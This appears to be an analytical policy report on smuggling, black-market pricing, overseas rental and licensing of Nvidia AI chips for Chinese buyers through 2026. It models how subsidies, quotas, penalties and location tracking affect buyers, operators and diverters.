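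Buyers paid so much more for immediate delivery because sellers often broke their promises to deliver later. The contract required a seller who passed the servers to somebody else to pay the buyer 30% of the contract's value. If a seller had agreed to a price of 7 million yuan and the price had reached 13 million by the time the server arrived, the seller could pay the 2.1 million penalty, sell to a new buyer and still make 3.9 million more than by honoring the contract. According to Zhou, the B300s available for immediate sale had reached the market this way.

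Most of the rest probably reflects scarcity inside China. After the November rule, Stan reports, sellers outside China offered thousands of B300s meant for data centres that rent to Chinese companies, but the price in Shenzhen stayed around $3 million. Older chips and workstation cards also rose in price, which suggests a general shortage of computing power. One cause was China's refusal to let in the H200s that Washington had approved, though Nvidia had made some small, tightly controlled shipments of AI chips by September (Fadilpasic 2026, *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch*). Demand was also growing, as Chinese models' share of the text that AI models process worldwide rose from 5% in March 2025 to 32% a year later, according to a Morgan Stanley note that Reuters cited.

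Legal risk is harder to separate from scarcity because it causes some of that scarcity. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, who has pleaded not guilty, over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme. Taiwan and Malaysia also opened investigations. Il Sole 24 Ore's *In China, Nvidia chips are selling at record prices* quotes a trader who told the Financial Times that "the loopholes have narrowed" and that the trade was becoming riskier for intermediaries. When some smugglers give up, those who remain can charge more, even if their own risk hasn't changed.

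Fines are probably a small part of that risk. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology in the year to May 2026. But $252 million of that concerned chip-making equipment, and at least part of a further $95 million settlement concerned design technology. Prison, seized goods and failed orders are bigger risks for smugglers. Gerut describes three people who allegedly tried to buy 750 servers for $170 million, 600 of them with restricted chips. A company's compliance checks stopped the order, and a second order for 500 servers also failed. Most of this risk arises outside China, where the export controls apply. Selling restricted chips is not illegal within China, according to Epoch AI, although 财经杂志 warns that brokers there could be charged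 as accomplices to smuggling.

The middlemen's share varies widely with their position in the chain. Zhou hoped for a fee of about 33,500 yuan per server, around 0.2% of the September price, while the magazine says the large profits go to transit companies based outside mainland China. In two cases in Epoch AI's database, hardware worth $50 million at the manufacturer's price sold for $103 million, and hardware worth $180 million sold for $230 million. The markups were 106% and 28%, before other costs.

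Probably very little of the premium is a payment for freedom from monitoring. The price had already passed 17 million yuan by 10 October, weeks before Nvidia began to require cloud companies in Southeast Asia to register with its tracking tool. Nothing else in 2026 seems likely to have made privacy worth $2 million more per server. The known buyers also tend to have ordinary plans for the servers. One investor told Caijing about a data centre in Guizhou with some 700 Nvidia machines, including 64 B300s, all rented to a large internet company.

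Reuters' sources said that many Chinese technology companies avoid keeping Nvidia hardware on their own books for fear of American sanctions. They want to hide the hardware itself, and would have much less reason to do so if they could buy it lawfully. Other customers may have stronger reasons for secrecy. One Shenzhen vendor also sells to Russians and Iranians, according to Stan. Such buyers might bid more than an internet company would, but they would affect the market price only if there were enough of them, or supply were small enough, for their bids to determine who gets the last servers.

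Smugglers have an interest in avoiding location checks. An employee of a chip services company told Caijing that servers ordered through Nvidia's agents must first be switched on in a third country and can then go to China through Hong Kong. Repeated checks would catch this move, but a single check at installation would not. If Nvidia's tracking closes that route, the premium may rise further.

At the end of 2025, buying a lawful, monitored B300 server at the American price would have saved a Chinese buyer about $70,000. If the quotes are real, by late November 2026 it would have saved $2.4 million or more. The crackdown and the growth in demand have therefore cut the required inducement by over $2 million per server, more than any plausible subsidy could. The saving helps only if Washington and Beijing both allow the sale.

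### What Nvidia's support is worth

Nvidia says that data centres built from smuggled chips are a "dead end" because it won't service or repair them. It told Reuters that diversion is "a recipe for failure" as systems become larger and more complex.

A substitute for that support already exists. Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation by a hardware review channel, found independent repair shops in China that salvage parts from dead circuit boards of banned GPUs and modify them by hand. Some sellers of smuggled B200 servers offered their own testing and after-sales support. A broken chip is therefore probably a nuisance more often than a total loss, at least when a small workshop can fix the fault.

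A repair shop's fee would understate the value of Nvidia's support, because the owner also loses the use of the server while it is broken. At the American rental rate, an eight-chip server earns about $1,380 a day. If official support prevented ten days of downtime a year, it would save about $14,000 a year in rent. Spare parts matter more, because one chip's share of the server's price is about $69,000 in America but $375,000 for a $3 million server. Going without a warranty has therefore become much more expensive as black-market prices have risen.

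These sums are still small compared with the premium. The price of a B300 server doubled between late 2025 and June 2026, even though Nvidia refuses to repair smuggled hardware. That refusal may have deterred some companies, which the prices would not show, but enough others were willing to buy without Nvidia's help that the price still rose.

Nvidia's argument is stronger for large training systems. When thousands of chips train one model together, a single fault can halt all of them. In a cluster of 1,000 eight-chip servers, an hour's stoppage wastes about $57,500 of computing at the American rental rate. Servers running a finished model can often work alone, so the others carry on when one breaks. Reuters described Chinese companies seeking B300s mainly to run finished models, where the threat to withhold service is weakest.

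Nvidia's newest designs may extend the problem to more buyers. Some of its Blackwell systems join 72 chips in one liquid-cooled rack, which would be far harder for a small workshop to install and repair than an eight-chip server. The prices in the table are all for eight-chip servers. That fits Nvidia's claim, but the racks' absence could also be because they weigh more than a tonne and are harder to smuggle.

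Support is a stronger inducement for a buyer with a lawful choice. A company that could buy a B300 for $550,000 with or without a location check might accept the check to save $14,000 a year in downtime and get access to spare parts, especially if its only objection were some installation work. Withholding the same support from a company in Shenzhen has much less effect, because that company can't choose a supported server instead.

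## China's refusal of chips it was allowed to buy

For parts of 2025 and 2026, the US government let Nvidia sell two Hopper chips, first the H20 and then the H200, to some companies in China. Both times, the Chinese government stopped most of the sales.

### The H20 in 2025

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China, limiting its performance to comply with US export controls. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter to 27 April 2025. On 9 April the US government told the company it now needed a licence to sell the chip to China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for surplus stock and purchase commitments.

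Washington reversed course that summer. According to Fortune (2025), President Trump offered to allow the sales in exchange for 15% of the revenue, but the government had not put this into a regulation by late August. A few Chinese customers had licences by then, but Nvidia recorded no H20 sales to China in the quarter to the end of July (Fortune, 2025).

On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained backdoors. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and American experts' claims that Nvidia already had the technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely. It published no evidence of a backdoor with the summons. Nvidia denied there was one, and its security chief, David Reber, wrote a few days later that building a kill switch into a chip would be a gift to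 hackers.

Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20. According to Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, the company earned only about $60 million under the new licences, about 1% of its H20 sales in the quarter of the ban. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in November 2025 that large orders had never materialised, and blamed geopolitics and growing competition inside China.

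### The H200 in 2026

In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which has roughly six times the H20's computing power. BIS set out the conditions on 13 January 2026. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) lists assurances about American supply and security, third-party testing, and protections against remote access by prohibited users. The rule also capped shipments to China at half the volume Nvidia sold to American customers.

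The licences require the chips to be inspected in the United States, so they have to enter the country on their way to China and incur a 25% tariff. Nvidia (2026) told investors that it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to its customers.

The licensed H200 is a mildly monitored chip. Testing happens before the sale, but the remote-access condition concerns who uses the chip afterwards.

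Within days of the rule, Chinese customs officials told shipping agents that H200s were not permitted, and other officials told technology companies to buy them only when necessary, according to Reuters. Washington had approved about ten buyers by May, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* (Tom's Hardware) explains that each purchase also needed approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) still described deliveries as negligible.

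Beijing relaxed the block a little that summer. By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to a Financial Times report that Tom's Hardware summarises. Regulators wanted each company to keep most of its allowance off the mainland and suggested Hong Kong, which does not have enough electricity to run the chips. In early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to a Reuters story on AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

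On 17 November Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. The lack of sales since then is weak evidence of Beijing's refusal, because Nvidia had also stopped shipping.

### How many H200s Nvidia sold

Nvidia has published revenue for these sales but no chip count. It sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Reuters had reported at the end of 2025 that Nvidia was asking Chinese customers for about $27,000 per H200. At that price:

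$2.4 billion ÷ $27,000 ≈ 89,000 chips

In the quarter before, Hopper shipments to China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89.0 billion in data-centre revenue, which adds at most $890 million, or 33,000 chips. Nvidia had reported no H200 revenue from the programme when it filed its annual report early in the year. Nvidia had therefore probably sold between 90,000 and 120,000 H200s to China by December 2026. The number could be lower if the price had risen or the revenue includes other equipment.

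| Quantity | H200 chips |
|---|---|
| Chinese orders for 2026, as Reuters reported in December 2025 | Over 2 million |
| American licences, if ten companies could each buy 100,000 | 1 million |
| Stock in Hong Kong, early November 2026 | 600,000 |
| Approvals that Beijing was considering in July 2026 | Possibly under 200,000 |
| Sales by December 2026 | 90,000–120,000 |

The second row is the most doubtful. The Financial Times put the allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, but Nvidia's filings describe the licensed quantities as small. The chips stocked in Hong Kong would be worth about $16 billion at $27,000 each, so Nvidia cannot have recorded most of them as sales to China.

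Nvidia's forecast suggests that even this limited opening was hard to foresee. In August the company assumed no revenue from data-centre processors in China for the quarter, but it then sold $2.4 billion of them there.

### How much the companies wanted the chips

Chinese companies ordered far more H200s than they received and paid heavily for unlicensed ones. In January 2026 black-market sellers were asking about 50% more than the official price for an H200 server, according to press reports. By the end of October the asking price had passed 6 million yuan (about $900,000), which AsiaOne says was three times the price a year earlier. At Nvidia's reported price, eight H200s would have cost $216,000. Even after adding the cost of the rest of the server, a company with a licensed supply probably saved more than half a million dollars per server.

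The companies that took delivery accepted the American conditions without being paid to, and the inducement they required was negative. But they stood to save so much by accepting that their acceptance is weak evidence of how much they minded the monitoring.

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that the export rules allow, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. That is almost fifteen times Nvidia's licensed Hopper revenue for the quarter. The orders show how much Nvidia hardware these companies wanted, but Beijing may not let the cards in.

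### Adding the state to the model

The model so far has one decision-maker, the buyer. In China a sale also needed the state's approval, and the state weighs different things. Suppose that one more imported server gives the country a benefit *B* from the extra computing. Against this, the state counts the expected harm from foreign control of the server (*K*) and the harm to Chinese chipmakers that lose a sale (*D*). If a foreign government also offers the Chinese state something worth *T*, the state approves the import when:

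*B* + *T* ≥ *K* + *D*

The inducement *S* goes to the company, so it does not appear in the state's condition. A sale requires both the company's condition and the state's condition to hold, so even an enormous *S* cannot produce a sale while the state's condition fails. An inducement could help indirectly if the company used it to lobby for approval, but the largest companies in China already wanted the chips badly and still did not get most of them.

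Assurances about foreign control can reverse a refusal only where the benefit is larger than the harm to domestic industry. Suppose, using invented figures, that *B* is $300,000, *K* is $100,000, *D* is $350,000 and *T* is zero. The state refuses because the harms exceed the benefit by $150,000. If Nvidia could prove beyond doubt that its chips contained no hidden controls, *K* would fall to zero, but the state would still refuse because *D* alone is larger than *B*. If *D* were $250,000 instead, the state would refuse at first, with harms exceeding the benefit by $50,000, but the same proof would lead it to accept.

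The terms also change with the number of servers. The first few thousand might be used for work that Chinese chips do badly, so *B* is high and *D* is low. Later servers increasingly take sales that Huawei could have made. A state that reasons this way will set a quota, which is roughly what Beijing did.

### Hidden controls or industrial policy

The fear of hidden controls had some basis, given the American proposals for location checks and the Reuters report of trackers in server shipments. The H200 licences may have increased that fear because they involve an inspection on American soil. The inspection reassures Washington about what it is exporting, but a suspicious official in Beijing could see it as a chance to tamper with the chips.

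Most of the Chinese government's later actions are easier to explain as industrial policy. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that regulators had asked Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers how their products compared with the Nvidia chips still on offer. The regulators concluded that the Chinese chips were about as good or better, and told companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia product for China. A government deciding whether it can do without imports would naturally compare performance, but that comparison would not show whether the Nvidia chips had backdoors.

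The choice of agency also suggests an economic motive. The internet regulator had raised the alarm over the H20, but the economic planners decided on each H200 purchase. In July 2026, according to a report in the Information cited by AsiaOne, officials told companies that they might get limited numbers of H200s for training AI models and should give priority to Chinese processors for running them. The H200's advantage over Chinese chips matters most in training. But security could also explain this division, because a remote shutdown would only delay a training run but could cut off a service that millions of people use.

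In 2025 provinces including Gansu and Guizhou also began to cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips, according to the Financial Times. In the model this is an inducement in the opposite direction, because it makes the unmonitored alternative cheaper, but it is a small one. A server that draws 10 kilowatts all year at 0.6 yuan per kilowatt-hour uses about 53,000 yuan of electricity, so the discount would save its owner less than $4,000 a year. Chinese chips also use more power for the same work, which would reduce the saving. The discount probably made it easier to obey Beijing, but on its own it could hardly have persuaded a company to give up Nvidia.

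Two further facts count against the idea that Beijing strongly feared backdoors. It let in tens of thousands of H200s in the second half of 2026, when the most obvious change since January was a worse shortage of computing power. And on 21 October Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is on the US government's trade blacklist, named a supplier for two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, according to EconoTimes. The purchase was tiny and the university's notice did not confirm delivery, but a government worried about American control would be expected to stop a blacklisted university from buying the cards.

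Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher cited in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), also favours the industrial explanation. In Feldgoise's view, Beijing cares more about finding customers for Chinese chipmakers than about getting Nvidia's superior products.

Part of the fear concerned dependence, which worries both security officials and industrial planners, so calling the fear a pretext would still be too strong. In July 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said on television that the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. A Chinese official who took this seriously would have wanted to limit purchases even of a chip certain to contain no hidden controls.

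### Which terms might have changed the outcome

If hidden controls were the main obstacle, Washington and Nvidia could have offered to let Chinese laboratories examine the hardware and its built-in software, or to hold the inspection in a neutral country. However, an examination can find a backdoor but can't prove that none exists. Monitoring would also undermine such offers, because a compulsory location check would give China's internet regulator a documented version of the feature it complained about in 2025, even if the check could only answer timing signals.

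If industrial policy was the main obstacle, better terms for the buyer could easily have backfired. A cheaper or faster Nvidia chip is more useful to ByteDance but also takes more sales from Huawei, so *B* and *D* both rise. Washington would have had a better chance with a small quota for work that Chinese chips do badly, since Beijing was already prepared to approve something like that. It could also have offered the Chinese state a direct benefit, such as easier access to chip-making equipment, but that would have weakened another part of the export controls and perhaps sped up the arrival of Chinese chips outside any monitoring scheme.

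To ease concern about dependence, the United States would have had to promise steady supply, and it was in a poor position to do so. It had stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again within months. A Chinese planner in January 2026 had good reason to expect the H200 licences to be just as temporary, and by November Nvidia had stopped shipping.

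## Overseas cloud operators and their Chinese customers

Chinese companies that could not import Nvidia's best chips could rent them abroad, which was mostly legal until November 2026. Cloud companies (the operators) bought the chips, and Chinese AI developers (the tenants) used them remotely. The two groups had different reasons to dislike monitoring. A dishonest operator, for example, could ship the chips to China instead of renting them out.

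### How Chinese labs rented chips abroad

Renting was legal because of how BIS defined an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that supplying computing power over a network fell outside its rules. A Malaysian company could therefore buy Nvidia chips, keep them in Malaysia and let a customer in Beijing use them. According to Wallstreetcn's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, a Caijing article from August 2026, companies could still break American law by renting controlled chips while on a US blacklist, hiding the real customer behind a shell company, or moving the chips to China.

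The early arrangements were clumsy. In March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with 60 hard drives in their suitcases, according to Huxiu's *中国AI大迁徙* (2026). The drives held training data that might have taken months to send over the internet. Their employer had rented about 300 servers in Malaysia, and the engineers planned to bring home only the finished model, which would be a few hundred gigabytes. Later tenants logged in from China instead. Many companies came to train their models abroad, where they could get large clusters of good chips, and run the finished models at home.

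The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that Chinese companies would have remote use of about 1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, according to Huxiu. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) cites the institute's estimate that this would be 23% of China's computing power in 2026, and that the share could possibly reach 32% by 2027. Between two-thirds and three-quarters of the rented chips were in Southeast Asia. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips at the end of 2025 was 660,000 H100-equivalents, so renting was probably at least as important as smuggling.

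Some tenants are known by name. According to Dina's *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (2026), ByteDance rented 2,304 B200s in Norway from the British neocloud Nscale and accounted for nearly 75% of Nscale's 2025 sales. The table lists other deals from Huxiu, Wallstreetcn and EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026).

| Tenant | Operator and place | Chips | Value | Status |
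|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Nscale, Norway | 2,304 B200s | Nearly 75% of Nscale's 2025 sales | Began in May 2025 |
| Tencent | Oracle, Southeast Asia | About 100,000 | $7 billion over five years | Oracle withdrew on 4 November 2026 |
| Tencent | Nscale, Indonesia | About 6,000 GB300s | Part of about $3 billion in deals with Chinese companies | Planned; Nscale faces review under the new US rule |
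| Moonshot | Indonesia | B300s | About $150 million | Moonshot reportedly withdrew |
| Moonshot | Thailand | GB300s | Unknown | Alleged by a White House official |

Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, wanted the Indonesian chips for its next flagship model. It also looked for capacity in Europe, mainly to run finished models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

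### Why labs rented instead of buying smuggled servers

Customers who rent chips give up some privacy. The operator knows who is paying and how many chips they use, though not necessarily what for. Outsiders can sometimes identify the customer too. Nscale's filings for its American share offering did not mention ByteDance, but a supporting document listed Spring, a Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance, as a significant customer (Morales, 2026, *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*). Big companies often sign leases through subsidiaries, so this is weak evidence that ByteDance wanted to hide.

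By late 2026 smuggled servers were so expensive that a company's choice to rent was little evidence of how much it valued privacy. Choices made at the end of 2025 are better evidence because the prices were closer. Renting eight B300s then cost about $319,000 a year at the American rate, while a smuggled eight-chip server cost about $570,000 in China. A company that wanted the server for more than two years would probably have paid less by buying the smuggled one.

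Large tenants could get much better terms. Tencent's deal with Oracle came to $70,000 per chip for five years:

$7 billion ÷ 100,000 chips ÷ 43,800 hours ≈ $1.60 per chip-hour

If those chips were B300s, renting eight of them for the five years would have cost $560,000, about the price of one smuggled server at the end of 2025. The rent probably also covered electricity and repairs.

China's largest technology companies could therefore rent chips or buy smuggled ones at roughly similar prices, and they did much of their training on rented machines whose operators knew who they were. They also accepted other drawbacks of renting. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* lists limited allocations, cross-border delays, less freedom to customise systems and, sometimes, queues. For these companies, *m* (the loss from being monitored) cannot have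 been larger than the advantages of renting over smuggling.

Those advantages may have been large, though. Renting was legal and available at a scale smugglers would have struggled to match. The Oracle deal covered the equivalent of 12,500 eight-chip servers, whereas the smuggling cases with known numbers mostly involve hundreds. A company that needed thousands of linked chips might have rented them even if it disliked being visible.

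DeepSeek, another leading Chinese lab, did its main training in China. According to Huxiu, it worked with Huawei engineers on Chinese chips, had trouble with unstable training and slow connections between chips, and repeatedly delayed a model. The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek had also used thousands of Nvidia chips that smugglers dismantled abroad and carried into China. Nvidia called such smuggling far-fetched, according to China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). DeepSeek may have trained in China because it wanted secrecy, control over its machines, or good relations with Beijing, but the choice doesn't show which.

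Being visible eventually hurt the tenants badly. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, publicly accused Moonshot of training on Nvidia chips in Thailand. By August BIS's enforcement arm was listing the countries where Chinese companies rented chips, separately from those with smuggling markets, according to The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*. Three months later Washington restricted the rentals, while companies in China that owned smuggled servers could keep using them.

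A Chinese lab with nothing to hide now has good reason to value unmonitored compute more than it did in 2025, because outsiders may ban a lawful arrangement after learning about it. A subsidy would do little to ease this fear. A long-term permission that the US government could not easily withdraw might do more, but the government's record with the H20 and H200 would make such a promise hard to believe.

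### The remote-access rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the sender knows that the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule applies to a subsidiary if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these places, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by leasing through a Singaporean subsidiary.

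"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). To find a chip's TPP, BIS multiplies its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. TechPowerUp's *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data Centers* gives about 15,800 for an H100, so the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

The limit is about 330 B200s. Nvidia rates the B300 at roughly 13,500 trillion four-bit operations per second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 54,000, so the limit is about 220 B300s, or 28 eight-chip servers. ByteDance's Norwegian cluster is about seven times the limit, and Tencent's planned Indonesian cluster is more than 25 times the limit. A small Chinese company could still rent a few dozen chips without anyone needing a licence.

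Operators cannot easily avoid the limit by splitting up a cluster. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones that share work. It also applies if an operator buys chips for permitted customers and later switches them to Chinese customers. If a data centre can't or won't provide information about its customers, BIS treats that as a warning sign and may presume that the exporter knew about the forbidden use.

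The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as software that chooses what a shopper or social media user sees next, but not systems that generate text, images, video or code. An operator that relies on the exemption therefore has to know what its customer uses the chips for, which a location check cannot show.

Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will decide case by case and could make licences conditional on close monitoring of what the Chinese tenants do. The tenants' response would be the best evidence yet of how much monitoring they would accept in return for lawful access.

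The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to any buyer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The exemption works like an inducement, since these companies avoid the licence requirement in return for some disclosure, but a Malaysian neocloud cannot get it however much it discloses.

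Nvidia began pushing operators in the same direction before the rule came out. In early November, its sales staff told cloud partners that new contracts would require them to sell at least 51% of their capacity to non-Chinese customers, according to a Financial Times report that Huxiu cites. After BIS published the rule, Nvidia warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*).

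### Rents and spare capacity after the rule

Chinese companies had expected restrictions. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters story from 12 November, describes them trying to reserve chips abroad while traders in China stockpiled smuggled ones. Some companies evidently treated overseas and smuggled chips as substitutes, and restricting lawful, visible access abroad probably pushed some of them towards hidden use of smuggled chips.

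After the rule took effect, operators in Asia had chips they had meant for Chinese tenants. Ronit Jain, chief executive of Liquid Compute, told Bloomberg that Asian neoclouds with excess capacity were "trying to broker it into the US". Stan reports that the rent for a B300 on Liquid Compute's index fell by 7% between the end of October and 24 November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus.

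Other figures are less clear. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) covers the week to 28 November and uses a different index, on which a B300 cost $10.85 an hour, about 50% more than on Liquid Compute's. If the loss of Chinese tenants had caused a general glut, the B200 should have become cheaper too, but its price rose. New orders for B300s still took 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, according to a Taiwanese newspaper that Stan cites.

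These prices give a rough estimate of what an operator loses by giving up Chinese customers. The $0.53 fall in the B300's hourly price on Liquid Compute's index comes to about $37,000 a year for an eight-chip server. If the server also stands idle for three months while the operator looks for a new tenant, the operator loses another $126,000 in rent. An inducement of $100,000 to $200,000 per server might compensate an operator for the first year. This is a large share of the server's $550,000 price, but far less than the premium on a smuggled one.

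Operators that built their business around Chinese tenants would lose more. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32% of the data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China, or 63% if every unknown tenant is Chinese. Bridge and DayOne together hold 35% of the capacity of the region's ten largest operators. They depend on Chinese customers, mainly ByteDance, and may have no other customer as large. Some lenders have reportedly frozen loans to projects in the region.

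### The allegations about Megaspeed

An operator can also serve Chinese customers by shipping them the chips. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that bought chips from Nvidia, is the best-known company suspected of helping Chinese customers get access to restricted chips. It could have done so by renting them chips in Malaysia, which was generally lawful before 19 November 2026, or by sending chips to China, which was not. Megaspeed denies illegally diverting any chips.

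The public evidence so far is stronger for business ties than for chip diversion. Company filings reviewed by Reuters show that an Alibaba subsidiary provided financing to Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company linked to Megaspeed. The filings do not show where any chips went, and an ordinary customer might finance its supplier this way.

Jensen Huang stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, returned to the post by the end of the month, and gave the company's account to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) wrote that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, and that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. He added that Nvidia was still investigating because recent press reports had raised more questions.

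Huang's statement covers only what he believed, so it doesn't establish whether the chips reached China. There are also reasons to treat it with caution. Nvidia profited from the sales, and Huang had an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. At the hearing, Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying to justify chip sales to China.

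### What a diverter gains per server

Whatever happened at Megaspeed, a dishonest operator has had a growing incentive to divert servers. Its gain per server is roughly the black-market premium. In late November 2026, that premium was about $2.45 million, based on the lower Shenzhen asking price of $3 million.

A diverter who is indifferent to risk will stop when the expected penalty is at least as large as this gain. If *G* is the gain per server and *F* is everything the diverter loses per server when caught, including seized profits, the chance of being caught must be at least *G* ÷ *F* to deter diversion.

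| Loss if caught, per server | End of 2025 (gain of $70,000) | April 2026 (gain of $450,000) | Late November 2026 (gain of $2.45 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 7% | 45% | Cannot deter |
| $5 million | 1.4% | 9% | 49% |
| $10 million | 0.7% | 4.5% | 25% |
| $50 million | 0.1% | 0.9% | 5% |

A fairly small risk of losing $1 million would have been enough to deter diverters at the end of 2025, but a year later even the certainty of that loss would not have deterred them. American law allows civil fines of up to twice the value of a transaction. If officials valued the server at its American price, the fine could reach $1.1 million, which is less than the gain from diverting it. If they valued it at $3 million, the fine could reach $6 million, which would deter diverters who faced at least a 41% chance of paying it.

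Epoch AI's median estimate is that about a quarter of smuggling becomes known, but that includes allegations by journalists, so the chance that a particular diverter pays a large penalty is surely lower. The losses in the table are also per server, whereas some punishments apply once per case. A diverter who sold 1,000 servers and lost $50 million would lose only $50,000 per server.

Most diverters probably gain less than $2.45 million per server, since buyers may never have paid the highest asking prices and the operator has to share the profit with brokers and transit companies. An operator that kept a quarter of the $2.45 million would gain about $610,000, and a 12% chance of losing $5 million would deter it.

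Unlike a shell company, an operator with a real data centre also gives up the rent it could have earned. If the rent averaged half the November rate over four years, a server would bring in about $1 million before electricity and staff costs, roughly $460,000 more than it cost to buy.

### How quotas and subsidies can reward diversion

Suppose a diverter with *N* servers receives a subsidy of *s* for each. Its expected profit is:

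*N* × (*G* + *s* − *qF*)

Both inducements raise this profit whenever diversion is profitable. With a gain of $2.45 million and a 10% chance of losing $10 million, the diverter expects to make $1.45 million per server. If the government doubles the diverter's quota from 500 servers to 1,000, the diverter's expected profit rises by $725 million. A subsidy of 5% of the American price adds much less, $27,500 per server, but it still goes to a company that diverts servers.

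A larger quota may also attract diverters. On the figures above, an extra server is worth about three times as much to a diverter as to an operator that rents it out honestly. The diverter will therefore apply more eagerly and accept more conditions, as long as it expects to get around them. A government that treated eagerness as a sign of honesty would end up favoring diverters over honest operators.

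This problem arises when a generous quota comes with a weak check, and a stronger check could solve it. If the check raised the chance of being caught from 10% to 30%, the expected penalty would be $3 million, more than the gain, and the diverter would have no use for the extra servers.

Governments can also release a quota in stages. Suppose an operator may buy 1,000 servers in ten batches of 100, and loses the rest of its quota if any server goes missing. Diverting the first batch would gain it $245 million but risk the honest profit on the other 900 servers, about $414 million. That threat alone would deter an operator with real customers if the chance of being caught was at least 59%, and other penalties would lower that threshold. The threat would not deter a company that never intended to rent out servers.

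Operators may also have motives other than profit. The New York Times reported that US authorities had concluded that the former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence asset. China denies this, and Reuters could not verify it. An operator working for a foreign government might divert chips even at a loss, so a calculation based on profit would underestimate the penalty needed to deter it.

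### Nvidia's tracking requirement

Nvidia's 30 November requirement that foreign neoclouds use Fleet Intelligence is a condition of supply, so Nvidia does not have to pay diverters to comply. Nvidia could stop selling chips to a diverter that refuses, whereas a diverter that refuses a voluntary check loses only the reward for accepting it.

*Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites after shipment and will apply the remote-access rule worldwide.

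Operators have said little publicly about the requirement, but a few days of silence is weak evidence that they accept it. Their response to the remote-access rule is more informative: Asian neoclouds started looking for American customers within days, and Oracle had already given up a $7 billion lease after American officials objected. Installing free tracking software costs far less than losing a large tenant, so most honest operators will probably accept it without any inducement. The long wait for new B300s strengthens Nvidia's position because an operator that refuses cannot quickly buy the same chips elsewhere. If the surplus of rented capacity grows, some operators may be more willing to forgo new Nvidia chips to keep their Chinese tenants.

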